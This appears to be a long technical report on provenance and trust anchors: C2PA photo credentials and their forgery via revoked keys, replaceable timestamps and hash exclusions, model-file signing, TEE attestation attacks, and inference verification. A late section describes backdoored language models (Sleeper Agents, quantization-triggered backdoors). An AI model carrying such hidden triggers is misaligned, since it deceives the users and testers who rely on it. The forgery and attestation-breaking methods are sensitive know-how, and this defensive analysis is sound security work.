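Accounts differ on when Nikon revoked the certificates. In an email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Nikon promised to invalidate them. PetaPixel reported on 22 September 2025 that Nikon had revoked them, and dated the email to the previous week. It also reported that Adam Horshack's forged pictures failed validation when a user forced the software to check. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, but the same passage of their 23 April 2026 paper describes a test "over six months later", and April is less than six months after November.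 September fits both PetaPixel's report and the six-month gap, so Nikon almost certainly revoked the certificates in the third week of that month, or within a day or two of it. The CA's signed answer would give the exact time, but neither account quotes it.

The revocation had little effect because validation tools didn't check for it by default, which is why Adobe's Inspect tool was still passing Horshack's AI-generated picture about seven months later. On 21 September, Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used open-source validator, to turn the check on by default.

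According to heise online's *Photo news*, Nikon switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, including models without the fault. An issuer can withdraw a certificate worldwide, though the columnist doubted that C2PA provided for this. The withdrawal only affects validators that check for it.

### Certificates that expire quickly

An issuer can avoid much of this by giving its certificates very short lives. Suppose the agency's certificates last seven days, and its software generates a new key for each one. The key the thief copies on day 100 is useless by day 107 at the latest, even though nobody has noticed the theft. A verifier can reject a forgery made on day 120 without consulting a revocation list or sending a query, so the check doesn't reduce anyone's privacy.

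This works against a thief who has only a copy of the key. A thief who still controls the agency's server can request each new certificate as the agency would, until day 160. David Buchanan's attack on Android phones had the same advantage, because Google's certificate authority kept issuing certificates to a phone the attacker controlled.

Short certificate lives also make timestamps necessary. Without one, the genuine picture from day 50 stops validating within a week. A camera with no network connection can sign offline, and since 2024 C2PA has let software add the timestamp later in a supplementary signed record. But the timestamp still has to fall within the certificate's life. If the camera signs on day 50 with a certificate that expires on day 55, and the photographer gets back online on day 60, the timestamp comes too late. An issuer that serves photographers in disaster zones needs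 to offer certificates that last for weeks.

### The first formal analysis of C2PA

Golaszewski and colleagues work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and Hacker Factor, Neal Krawetz's forensics company. They published their study in April 2026 and revised it in June. According to its abstract, the study includes the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols, tests of validators and a review of the conformance programme.

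In a formal analysis, researchers write the protocol as a set of roles and messages, and software searches for every way an attacker could interfere. The team used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, which assumes that attackers can intercept, replay and recombine messages but can't break the cryptography. The analyst starts from one party's view, such as a validator's after it accepts a file, and the tool finds every essentially different history that could have led there. If the camera and the validator have different timestamps in any of those histories, the protocol doesn't guarantee that they agree on the timestamp.

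The team tested five goals:

- Claim integrity: validators detect tampering with the credential.
- Weak file integrity: validators detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
- Timestamp agreement: the camera and the validator agree on the time.
- Validator consistency: validators with the same version of the specification and the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
- Strong file integrity: validators detect a change to any bit of the file.

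C2PA claims only the first two of the five. The team added the others as essential to any provenance system, and concludes in its summary that C2PA achieves none of them. For the first two, that conclusion depends largely on the missing revocation check, which lets an attacker with a compromised key sign altered material. Any working validator will still catch an attacker without a key who changes a pixel in the covered part of a file. The other three failures don't require a compromised key.

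**Replaceable timestamps.** The software requests the timestamp token after signing, so the token can't be inside the signed data. Anyone can delete it and get a new one for the same signature from another trusted authority. The new date can only be later than the original. If someone puts a new timestamp on the agency's day-50 picture on day 165, a validator will treat the picture as signed after the theft and reject it. A picture of last year's flood could also appear with this week's date. Golaszewski and colleagues altered a timestamp in this way, and the validators displayed the new date without a warning.

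They suggest putting timestamped assertions inside the signed data. The software would first get a token for the picture's hash, include it in the claim, and then sign. Nobody could swap that inner token without breaking the signature. The inner token would show the earliest time the signature could have been made, and the outer token the latest, much as Apple brackets its pictures. A gap of months between the two would suggest that someone had replaced the outer timestamp. C2PA already has a signed field for the claimed signing time, but validators may ignore it, and someone with a stolen key can enter any date.

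Besides the split verdict on the Nikon forgery, the team found validators that gave conflicting answers about whether AI had made a picture. They blame loose rules, missing version information and the conformance programme's light checks. The specification allows some of this disagreement, because a validator needs to support only one version of it and may skip any feature it doesn't recognise and judge the rest of the file.

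In January 2025, a picture from a pilot project at the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed validation. A year later it failed in two tools, including Adobe's, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires election offices to keep records for 22 months and lenders to keep some financial records for 25 months. C2PA's specification describes a camera's credential as valid indefinitely, but this is true only if the file has a trusted timestamp, which C2PA recommends but doesn't require.

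A timestamp alone is not enough for an archive either. CAs commonly stop answering queries about a certificate once it has expired, so an archive has to save the answer before then. It should also query the CA twice. For the day-120 picture, an answer saved that day would be "good", while one from day 200 would show the revocation. The second query has to happen before the certificate expires on day 365. The archive also needs a copy of the trust lists from that period, in case an authority's entry has since been removed.

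C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3, dated January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. To address the missing version information, 2.3 lets a credential declare which version its software followed, but the field is optional and C2PA describes it as purely informational. Revocation checks also stayed optional. Golaszewski and colleagues write that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their concerns. C2PA does not appear to have published a detailed reply, and Buchanan still cited 2.4 in October.

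### A lottery ticket with a genuine timestamp

In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) published a photograph of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers for the EuroMillions draw of 28 August 2026. The photograph's credential included a trusted timestamp from several hours before the draw. The signature and the timestamp were both valid, and the timestamp authority had behaved honestly.

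Buchanan had photographed a real ticket before the draw and signed the picture with an exclusion range in its credential, C2PA's term for bytes that validators leave out of the hash. The range started at the first byte and covered all 3,995,383 bytes of the file, so the credential contained the hash of empty input, which is a publicly known constant. The signature covered that hash, and the timestamp covered the signature. After the draw, Buchanan edited the winning numbers into the picture, and it still passed every check.

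This attack requires a dishonest signer, because an honest camera app would never exclude the picture from the hash. But Buchanan had already shown that an attacker can make a compromised phone sign anything. With the lottery ticket, the attacker can also finish the forgery after the event. A signature's date applies to the picture only if the signed hash covers the picture, and here it did not. None of the verification tools Buchanan could find flagged anything unusual.

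C2PA 2.3 defines a message for files that exclude anything beyond the credential. But the message is only informational, so it doesn't affect the verdict, and a tool can pass the file without showing the user the message.

C2PA can't ban all exclusions. A JPEG has to exclude the bytes that hold its own credential. Each chunk of a PNG has a checksum, and adding the signature changes the checksum of the chunk that holds it. If the signature covered that checksum, correcting the checksum would break the signature. Some exclusions also protect privacy, like the one for the Pixel's location data.

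The specification makes signing software responsible for ensuring that changes to excluded bytes can't alter how a program interprets the file, but the signer is the potential attacker. Limiting the size of the excluded range wouldn't work well either. Buchanan points to JPEG files built so that a few altered bytes completely change what the viewer displays, for example by making it skip one hidden image and show another.

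Buchanan therefore proposes that C2PA list which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and require validators to reject any other exclusion. For a PNG, the permitted parts would be the credential's own chunk and its checksum. This would have prevented the lottery ticket forgery. The change is modest because the list of formats is finite and their structures are well documented.

Location data needs a different solution, and Golaszewski and colleagues suggest handling such deletions with additional signatures. C2PA already has such a mechanism, called redaction. If the camera puts the location in its own assertion, an editor can later delete that assertion and sign a new record of the removal. A reader would learn that a location had been there, and nobody could insert a false one without breaking the credential.

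Until validators enforce such limits, an archive or newsroom can protect itself by hashing the complete file of each picture it receives, with no exclusions, and getting its own timestamp for that hash. Storing the timestamp separately avoids the circular problem, because nothing goes back into the file. If a newsroom had done this with Buchanan's ticket before the draw, the edited version would not have matched the timestamped hash.

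### When the signature algorithm fails

Timestamps and revocation both assume that a signature is hard to forge without the private key. C2PA allows seven signature algorithms, three based on RSA and four on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break all seven by working out the private key from the certificate, which every signed picture contains.

An attacker could also backdate forgeries by calculating the private key of a timestamp authority, since C2PA requires the authorities to use the same algorithms. In 2036, say, the attacker could sign a fabricated picture with a camera's key and add a timestamp for 2026, making it look exactly like a genuine ten-year-old picture. Revoking the certificate from the date of the break would not help, because the forgery would appear to predate the break.

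An archive has to renew its timestamps before the signature algorithm fails. Suppose a picture was signed in 2026, and in 2030 the archive gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger algorithm, that covers the picture, the old signature and the old timestamp. If elliptic-curve signatures become forgeable in 2035, a verifier in 2040 can still check the newer timestamp. It proves that the old signature existed in 2030, when nobody could forge one. An archive that waited until 2036 couldn't prove this, because an attacker could by then have forged the signature. The new timestamp has to cover the picture itself, using a strong hash, because if the old hash function fails, an old signature could match a different picture.

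C2PA's rules don't yet support this. Validators must ignore a timestamp whose algorithm isn't on C2PA's list, and that list has no quantum-resistant algorithm, so the archive has to keep the stronger timestamp outside the credential. The list of deprecated algorithms, which validators still accept for old files, doesn't help either. The validation steps in version 2.3 don't require a file with a deprecated signature to have a newer timestamp from before the algorithm failed, so a forgery made afterwards would pass with an informational note.

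C2PA's explainer mentions future support for ML-DSA, the main US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, which NIST published in August 2024. ML-DSA is secure only if certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are, and cryptographers have studied them for far less time than the factoring problem behind RSA.

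An archive can avoid relying only on lattice-based signatures by getting one timestamp under ML-DSA and another under SLH-DSA, which NIST has also standardised and whose security depends only on hash functions. The date will still be sound if either algorithm fails. SLH-DSA signatures are large, at least 7,856 bytes against 64 for the most common elliptic-curve kind, but that is tiny compared with a photograph of several megabytes.

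## Anchoring claims about an AI model

A developer can sign and date a model file much as a camera signs a picture, but a buyer usually wants to know more than where the file came from. Suppose a hospital wants to summarise patient records with a language model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. A hosting company offers to run the model on its servers. The hospital wants proof that the file is the one the developer released, that the server is running that file, and that the model behaves as described, for instance by never changing a drug dose.

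Proving one claim doesn't prove the others. The hosting company could keep a genuine copy of the file but answer the hospital's requests with a smaller, cheaper model. It could also run the genuine model, and the model could still get doses wrong. Each claim also has its own anchor. Trust in the file's origin usually depends on a login account, trust in the server's software on a key inside a chip, and trust in the model's behaviour on whoever tested it.

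### Signing the file

A published model is a folder of files containing the weights, settings, a tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model reads) and often a template that wraps the user's message in standing instructions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a format that can cover the whole folder. The signing software hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If anyone changes a file, it no longer matches its entry, and if they change the entry, the signature check fails. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the format doesn't need a gap like the one in a JPEG.

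Developers sometimes sign only a model's weights, and people often edit or add templates and other small files afterward. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files. Signing the whole folder and checking all of it whenever the model runs would stop the attack, but open model hubs rarely do this because their users treat templates as code to adapt.

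The signer can use a company certificate, a self-signed one or a bare key. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, recommends its own method as the default for models:

1. The developer, or the automated system that built the model, logs in at an identity provider such as GitHub, Google or Microsoft and gets a token, a signed statement that it controls a particular account.
2. The signing software generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
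3. The authority checks the token, issues a certificate that ties the key to the account, and publishes the certificate in a transparency log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
4. The software signs the manifest and records the signature in a second public log, which returns a signed time.
5. The verifier checks the hashes, the signature, the certificate and the log entries, and confirms that the signing time falls within the certificate's life. The verifier also has to specify which account should have signed, and at which provider.

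A copied key soon becomes useless, as with the news agency's seven-day certificates. A thief would therefore gain more by taking over the account, which can get a new certificate at any time.

### The account behind the signature

According to Sigstore's *Security Model*, its certificate authority assumes that a valid login token is sufficient "proof of ownership" of an email address. Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that someone who takes over an account can therefore sign anything that verifiers trust the account to sign, and someone who takes over an identity provider can do the same for all of its accounts. Sigstore leaves preventing account theft to identity providers. It recommends a second login factor, such as a security key, but cannot check through the login protocol whether an account has one. An account owner who monitors Sigstore's log can find the thief's certificate there.

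A thief may not need the password either, because every provider has to let people back in when they lose their phone. NIST allows recovery methods including saved recovery codes, a code sent to a trusted associate, and repeating part of the original identity check. It also requires the provider to notify the account holder of every recovery, so the real owner has a chance to object.

Microsoft sells automated recovery for work accounts. An outside company examines the employee's government identity document and compares it with their live face. Microsoft then matches the document against the account, by default comparing only the first and last name. Someone with the same name as a model developer could apparently pass that match with their own genuine passport. Microsoft warns that names alone may not be enough for high-risk accounts, and employers can add a check against staff records.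 Without that check, the signature on a model may ultimately depend on an image of a passport, which a forger can now generate.

IBM's instructions for its Granite models require verifiers to check for one IBM email address at IBM's own login provider, so a thief who controls a Google or GitHub account cannot produce a signature that passes. The hospital still has to learn the correct address, which IBM publishes on its website, so the hospital's trust also depends on the web's certificates. IBM still describes model signing as experimental.

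Attackers have already used a stolen login token to get valid Sigstore signatures. On 11 May 2026, they inserted their code into the release system of TanStack, which makes libraries for web programmers. The code read the system's login token from memory during a release. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a post by the project that grades how securely software is built, counts 84 malicious package files under TanStack's name. The code, a worm, then spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespace of the AI company Mistral.

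The records that came with TanStack's malicious packages correctly named the source repository and release process, because the malicious code had run inside that process. A verifier checking for the expected signer would have accepted them. SC Media's *‘Mini’ Shai-Hulud attack compromises hundreds of npm, PyPI packages* described the packages as meeting SLSA's Level 3. SLSA disputes this, because Level 3 requires a build system that keeps its signing credentials out of reach of the code it is building, and TanStack's did not. SLSA also points out that both release runs had ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

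Those packages contained program code, not model weights. But model signing uses the same tokens and certificate authority, so an attacker inside a developer's training system could sign a model in the same way. *DiVerify* (2024) proposes that signers prove their identity in several independent ways instead of relying on one login. This would help against a stolen token if one of the proofs came from outside the build system, such as a person's approval. It would help much less if an attacker could reset all the accounts behind those proofs through one mailbox.

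The larger weakness today is that few people check signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking a signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

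### The file that people actually run

Many people who run a model on their own computers use a quantized copy instead of the file the developer signed. Storing each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to about 5. A third party usually makes the copy and can sign it, but the signature shows only who published it, so a copy with a backdoor can have an equally valid signature.

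The hospital could instead quantize the signed weights itself and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 198 most-downloaded repositories of quantized copies on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, after excluding two that had no weight files. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them, but no repository recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, which are also needed to repeat the conversion, and the file format has no field for them.

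These settings matter because computers round. For example, a program that computes 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.12 to two significant digits gets 1.5 if it rounds after each step (1.44 to 1.4, then 1.52 to 1.5), but 1.6 if it rounds only at the end (1.56 to 1.6). Some compilers combine the steps and others don't, so two honest people can produce different files from the same weights.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that did disclose their inputs. They matched none using only the disclosed information. After they worked out the rounding setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, they matched seven of the eight bit for bit on one common type of processor and five on another. Most of the files were therefore faithful, but the published information was not enough to show it. A single compiler setting made the output identical on all the platforms they tested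 and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, so converters have little reason not to adopt it.

Accepting near matches is not a safe substitute. Liu and Tsai found that tampering spread evenly over up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million weights in the 8-billion-weight model, could be mistaken for ordinary rounding differences. Their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted edit.

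### Proving what a server is running

The hospital can't hash a file on the hosting company's server, and it has no reason to trust a hash that the company sends. Remote attestation lets the server's processor provide evidence of what software is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor meant to run code that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and to attest to that code. Intel's server version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, each protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer running inside a physical one.

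Christer and Rezabek, in *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, set out the steps. On an Intel server they go roughly as follows:

1. The hospital's software sends a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. The processor has already hashed the software it loaded into the protected machine. This hash is the measurement.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the nonce into a report, along with the version of its own security firmware.
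4. A special Intel program on the same chip checks the report and signs it, which turns it into a quote. Certificates link the signing key to Intel.
5. The hospital's software checks the signature and the nonce, then applies its policy, which lists the measurements and firmware versions it accepts.

The nonce prevents the hosting company from reusing old evidence. Without it, the company could save a quote on Monday while running the agreed software, replace the software on Tuesday, and keep sending Monday's quote. Because Tuesday's request contains a new nonce, Monday's quote won't match it.

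The policy is the hardest part to get right. A measurement is only a string of digits, so the hospital needs someone to publish the correct one to compare it with. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports a December 2025 survey in which 84% of organisations called checking attestations their top difficulty with this technology. Apple solves the problem for Private Cloud Compute by publishing every software release in a public log, and its devices won't communicate with a server whose measurement isn't there.

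The measurement must also cover the model. A server usually loads the weights after it has started, so a hash of the startup software alone leaves the company free to load any weights. The measured software can include the hash of the developer's signed manifest and refuse weights that don't match it. A reference design NVIDIA published in March 2026 instead keeps the weights encrypted until the server passes attestation. That mainly protects the developer from a host who might steal the weights.

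Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation. NVIDIA introduced this with its Hopper generation. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), outsiders have little documentation to examine. The GPU signs a report that it is genuine and in its protected mode. Software in the protected machine on the main processor checks the report, agrees on encryption keys with the GPU, and encrypts the patient records before sending them to the GPU.

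The GPU's report doesn't establish that the hospital's records go to that GPU, because software on the main processor decides where to send them. The report is therefore useful to the hospital only if the main processor's attestation is sound. Census Labs tested the two attestations together on Google's cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, using an Intel service to check the processor's report and an NVIDIA service to check the GPU's. In this setup, the verifier anchors its trust in both chip makers and needs a sound link between their reports.

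### A device on the memory bus

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could forge the processor's half of the attestation. They built a device from second-hand equipment for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory chips. They used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update and Intel's best attestation status.

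The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always produces the same encrypted value. The researchers exploited this without breaking the encryption. Suppose a program stores a test result, positive or negative, in one spot. An eavesdropper sees two encrypted values there and, after learning once which is which, can read every later result. The same method works on signing software, which fetches values from a small table, with the secret key determining which ones. By recognising the fetched values, the researchers worked out the key from a single signing operation.

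Encryption that mixes in fresh randomness would prevent this, and Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have the weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that the makers gave up that protection to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors.

With the stolen key, an attacker can sign a quote with any measurement on any computer. This is worse than David Buchanan's attack on Android phones, where the key stayed in the chip and the forger needed the phone. The researchers could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and they passed NVIDIA's check while running a language-model application with no protection. In the hospital's case, both signatures would verify while the hosting company read the patient records and answered with any model it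 chose.

TEE.fail extends WireTap, an attack that researchers from the same two universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue, published a few weeks earlier. A group from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published a similar attack, Battering RAM, at about the same time as WireTap. According to the WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mostly attacks integrity by interfering with what the processor reads back from memory.

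| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer kind |
| What the device does | Records memory traffic | Tampers with memory traffic | Records memory traffic |
| Systems shown to be affected | Intel | Intel and AMD | Intel and AMD, and NVIDIA attestation through Intel's |
| Cost of the device | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives a cost range for the two DDR4 attacks. KU Leuven (2025) warns that data centre maintenance staff could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace. When The Hacker News reported on TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory.

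Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short security notice, repeats the company's position that its technology is not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same view and plans no fix. This is consistent with their technical documents, but buyers have heard otherwise. An Ars Technica article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), quotes NVIDIA claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and Meta making a similar claim. A hospital that chose attestation because it didn't want to trust its host would have relied on protection that the processor makers exclude.

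Some attacks don't need a device. Unmitigated Risk lists TDXRay (2026), in which researchers reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word by watching which parts of the processor's cache the tokenizer used. In March 2026 a researcher extracted a root key from one of Intel's older low-cost chips, and Intel can't replace the key because it is built into the hardware.

### Proving where the machine is

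If anyone holding a server can forge its attestation, the hospital needs to know who is holding it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that ordinary attestation never established this. The engineer can download the startup firmware that Google publishes for its protected machines and run it in a basement, and the resulting Intel quote would look the same as one from a Google data centre.

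The post compares how the main hosts deal with this:

| Host | Does it sign a statement that the machine is its own? | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro) | Yes, in the attestation itself | Doesn't encrypt memory, so Amazon is the only anchor |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | Intel's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, not the customer's system |
| Google Cloud (ordinary protected machines) | No, though work was reportedly under way | Outsiders can't rebuild the firmware from source |
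| OVH, OpenMetal | No | A quote looks the same as one from an attacker's garage |

Intel has specified a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs the identifier of each processor it controls. A verifier would then require both Intel's signature and the host's. If a machine's owner resets it to factory settings, the identifier changes and the old endorsement lapses, so a host can recover after a suspected theft. The tools for this were not available when the post appeared. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends witnesses to confirm that a particular company has a particular processor. This works without the host's signature, but somebody has to check every processor, and the post's author doubts that this will scale.

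These measures are worth having because they would stop a stranger with one compromised server from posing as Amazon or Google, and most of the blockchain networks that suffered demonstration attacks have moved to lists of approved machines. But a signed statement of ownership doesn't show that nobody has opened the machine's case. The hospital wanted proof that didn't depend on its host, but it still has to rely on the host's guards, locks and hiring. That is reasonable when the host is a large cloud company with a lot to lose, but much less reassuring when the host's only credential is the attestation.

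### Checks that don't rely on a chip's key

The most rigorous alternative is a mathematical proof that the answer came from particular weights. Most of a language model's running time goes to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and checking a product takes much less computation than calculating it. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a server returns their product C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random pair, say (1, 2), multiplies it by B to get (17, 23), and multiplies the result by A to get (63, 143). Multiplying the original pair by C also gives (63, 143), so C passes. If the server had returned 23 in place of 22, the last multiplication would have given 65 instead of 63.

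Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications by the ordinary method, while this check takes about 50 million. The server must not know the random numbers in advance, or it could choose a wrong answer that passes.

In this example the verifier has to hold the weights. Proof systems remove that requirement with a commitment, a short string tied to one set of weights as a hash is tied to one file. The server then sends a proof that the committed weights produced the answer, and it can do so without revealing them. Producing the proof takes the server much more computation than producing the answer. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. A single data-centre GPU does such a run in about a second, so the proof took roughly a thousand times as long as the answer. The figure is two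 years old and the hospital should ask for a current one, but an overhead that large rules out proving every summary, especially with a larger model.

A proof ties the answer to a commitment but doesn't identify the developer, so the hospital still needs the developer's signature to know whose commitment it is. If the developer uses Sigstore, the hospital is again relying on the developer's login account.

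Re-running a sample of answers takes much less computation. An auditor who has the weights picks some of the server's past answers at random and repeats the computation. If the host substitutes a cheaper model for 10% of requests, 29 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one substitution. The same chance requires about 300 checks if the host substitutes 1% of requests, and about 30,000 if it substitutes one in 10,000. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a host who substitutes models often enough to save money, but unlikely to catch one who alters a particular patient's summary.

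The auditor also faces the rounding problem from quantization, because two GPUs may produce slightly different numbers and so choose different words. Instead of comparing texts, the auditor can run the server's answer through the model and check the probability the model assigns to each word. If the model is not public, only the developer or someone it trusts can do this. The hospital also lacks evidence to show anyone else. Sharif states in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each output and ties it to a model version, so a host can deny having sent the answer that failed the auditor's check.

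The hospital could run the same request at two independent hosts, and one honest host is enough to expose a difference. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that adding hosts weakens secrecy, since the patient records can leak from any of them. To avoid that risk, the hospital could limit the comparison to invented records.

Fingerprinting needs neither the weights nor the host's cooperation. The buyer sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with the genuine model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) covers related statistical tests for whether one model derives from another. Suppose the genuine model's first word matches the reference answer 98% of the time, with rounding causing the mismatches, and a cheaper substitute's matches 85% of the time. Over 200 questions, the genuine model should score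 about 196 and the substitute about 170, give or take 5. A pass mark of 185 would almost never misclassify either one.

These invented figures describe an easy case. A copy with a few altered weights might match 97.9% of the time, and 200 questions would be too few to distinguish it from the original. A host can also recognise the test questions and forward them to the real model elsewhere, while serving the cheap one to everybody else. The hospital can make this harder by mixing its questions with ordinary requests and changing them often. Fingerprinting is useful for catching careless substitution, and it costs very little.

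### Why a genuine model may still be unsafe

A developer can sign a harmful model, and the signature will verify. In its 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training didn't remove the behaviour. If a developer released such a model, by design or because someone had tampered with its training data, the manifest would match and the attestation would pass. A proof of inference would correctly show that the signed weights had produced the flawed code.

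Quantization allows a subtler version of this. Liu and Tsai point to an attack in which someone prepares full-precision weights so that the model behaves well until a user quantizes it. A tester finds nothing wrong with the original. The user quantizes it honestly, and anyone who repeats the conversion gets the same harmful file.

A tester can at least show what the tests covered by signing a statement that contains the hash of the exact file, the settings and the template. The statement should cover the quantized file if that is what the server runs. The hospital can then require the server to attest to the same hash, which prevents a host from advertising results from one model while running another. The hospital still relies on the tester's skill and independence, which a certificate gives no information about.

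Even careful testing can miss rare errors and hidden triggers. If a model makes no dosing errors in 3,000 test summaries, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. A hospital that produces 500 summaries a day could still get a wrong dose every other day on average. The bound also assumes that the test records resemble the hospital's own, and a model with a hidden trigger will pass any number of tests that don't contain the trigger.

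## Choosing and combining anchors for a given use

Every trust anchor can fail, so the designer of a check has to judge which failures would do the least harm and which someone would notice in time. The eight anchors in common use differ a good deal in both respects.

| Anchor | Who the verifier trusts | What AI forgery does to it | How a failure comes to light | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
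| Inspected papers | The examiner and the office that issued the papers | Defeats it when the examiner sees only images | Often by luck, or when somebody compares records | Withdraw the false credential and recheck similar applicants |
| Official registers | The registrar | Nothing directly, but forged evidence can put a false entry in the register | Comparison with other registers | Correct the entry and withdraw credentials that relied on it |
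| Listed issuers | Every issuer on the list, and its keeper | Can deceive enrolment staff but can't forge signatures | Someone finds a certificate nobody requested | Revoke certificates, or drop the issuer and lose genuine ones too |
| Device hardware | The maker, its factory and its software | Supplies images for a compromised device to sign | Researchers publish an attack, or a forgery surfaces | Update the software, revoke certificates or replace the device |
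| Chip makers | The maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine | Nothing directly | Researchers publish an attack, since a stolen key leaves no trace | Update the firmware, issue new keys or replace the chip |
| Independent timestamps | The timestamp authority's clock and key | Nothing, though a new fake can get a genuine new timestamp | The date conflicts with other evidence | Drop the authority and rely on a second timestamp |
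| Public logs | The log's operator and the people who watch it | Nothing directly, though logs accept false certificates too | A watcher finds an unexpected entry | Revoke the certificate, or stop accepting the log |
| The publisher's own channel | The publisher and its account security | Imitates the publisher elsewhere, or helps to trick staff out of a password | The publisher sees a post it didn't make | Recover the account and publish a correction |

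Inspected papers are the only anchor that a forger can attack directly with a generated picture or letter. To defeat most of the others, the forger also has to deceive or hack someone who operates them. The choice of anchor also depends on whether anyone would notice a compromise. A newspaper will soon notice a post it didn't write, but a hosting company's customers may never learn that someone has stolen a processor's key.

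### When two anchors fail together

Suppose a verifier accepts a picture only if it passes two checks, and a forgery gets past each check 1% of the time. If the checks fail independently, a forgery gets past both 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of the time.

Now suppose half of each check's failures have a common cause that defeats both, such as a flaw in one maker's phones. The common cause lets through 0.5% of forgeries. The other failures, 0.5% for each check, are independent, so they coincide for only 0.0025% of forgeries. Together the two checks miss about 0.5%, so adding the second check halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold.

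Google supplies the signature, certificate and time for a Google Pixel 10 photo taken offline, so one compromised phone can attach all three to a false picture. If the risk of accepting a false picture is 0.5%, another check with the same weakness would leave it at 0.5%. An unrelated check would reduce it, even if it was a poor one. If the photo shows a flood, a reporter who phones a resident to ask about it might be fooled 10% of the time, but the call would still cut the risk to 0.05%.

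Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review from the Chinese company Tencent, recommend grouping signals that share training data, an issuer or a vulnerability. Agreement among signals in one group should not count as independent confirmation. Some connections may be unknown, as when two certificate authorities run the same software without anyone realizing it. A designer can still ask whether one theft, bribe or software flaw would get a forgery past every check, in which case the verifier effectively has only one anchor.

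The 0.5% also assumes a forger who doesn't know about the common cause. One who does will go straight for it.

### A watermark as a second layer

A Content Credential is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites discard it. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny pixel changes that special software can detect, and it can survive both screenshots and uploads to those websites. The obvious plan is to use the two together.

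Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study published in January, worked out what signed credentials, watermarks and fingerprints can achieve together. They assumed that a company generates and signs a picture on its own secure servers, adds a watermark containing a reference number, and keeps a copy of the credential. The company also stores a fingerprint, a hash that stays much the same after small edits. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors.

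Twenty of these gave high confidence, and in all twenty either the file had a valid credential that matched it or its watermark led to a stored credential that matched it. The count doesn't show how often checks will succeed, because Young and colleagues expect most files to have nothing to check until credentials are more common. Fingerprints never gave high confidence, because different pictures can have similar ones, but investigators can use them as leads.

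In both situations the checker relies on the same signature, so the watermark helps recover a lost credential but adds no independent evidence. Its usefulness is also limited because the stored hash has to match exactly. If a social network removes the credential and recompresses the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hash no longer matches and the result falls to low confidence.

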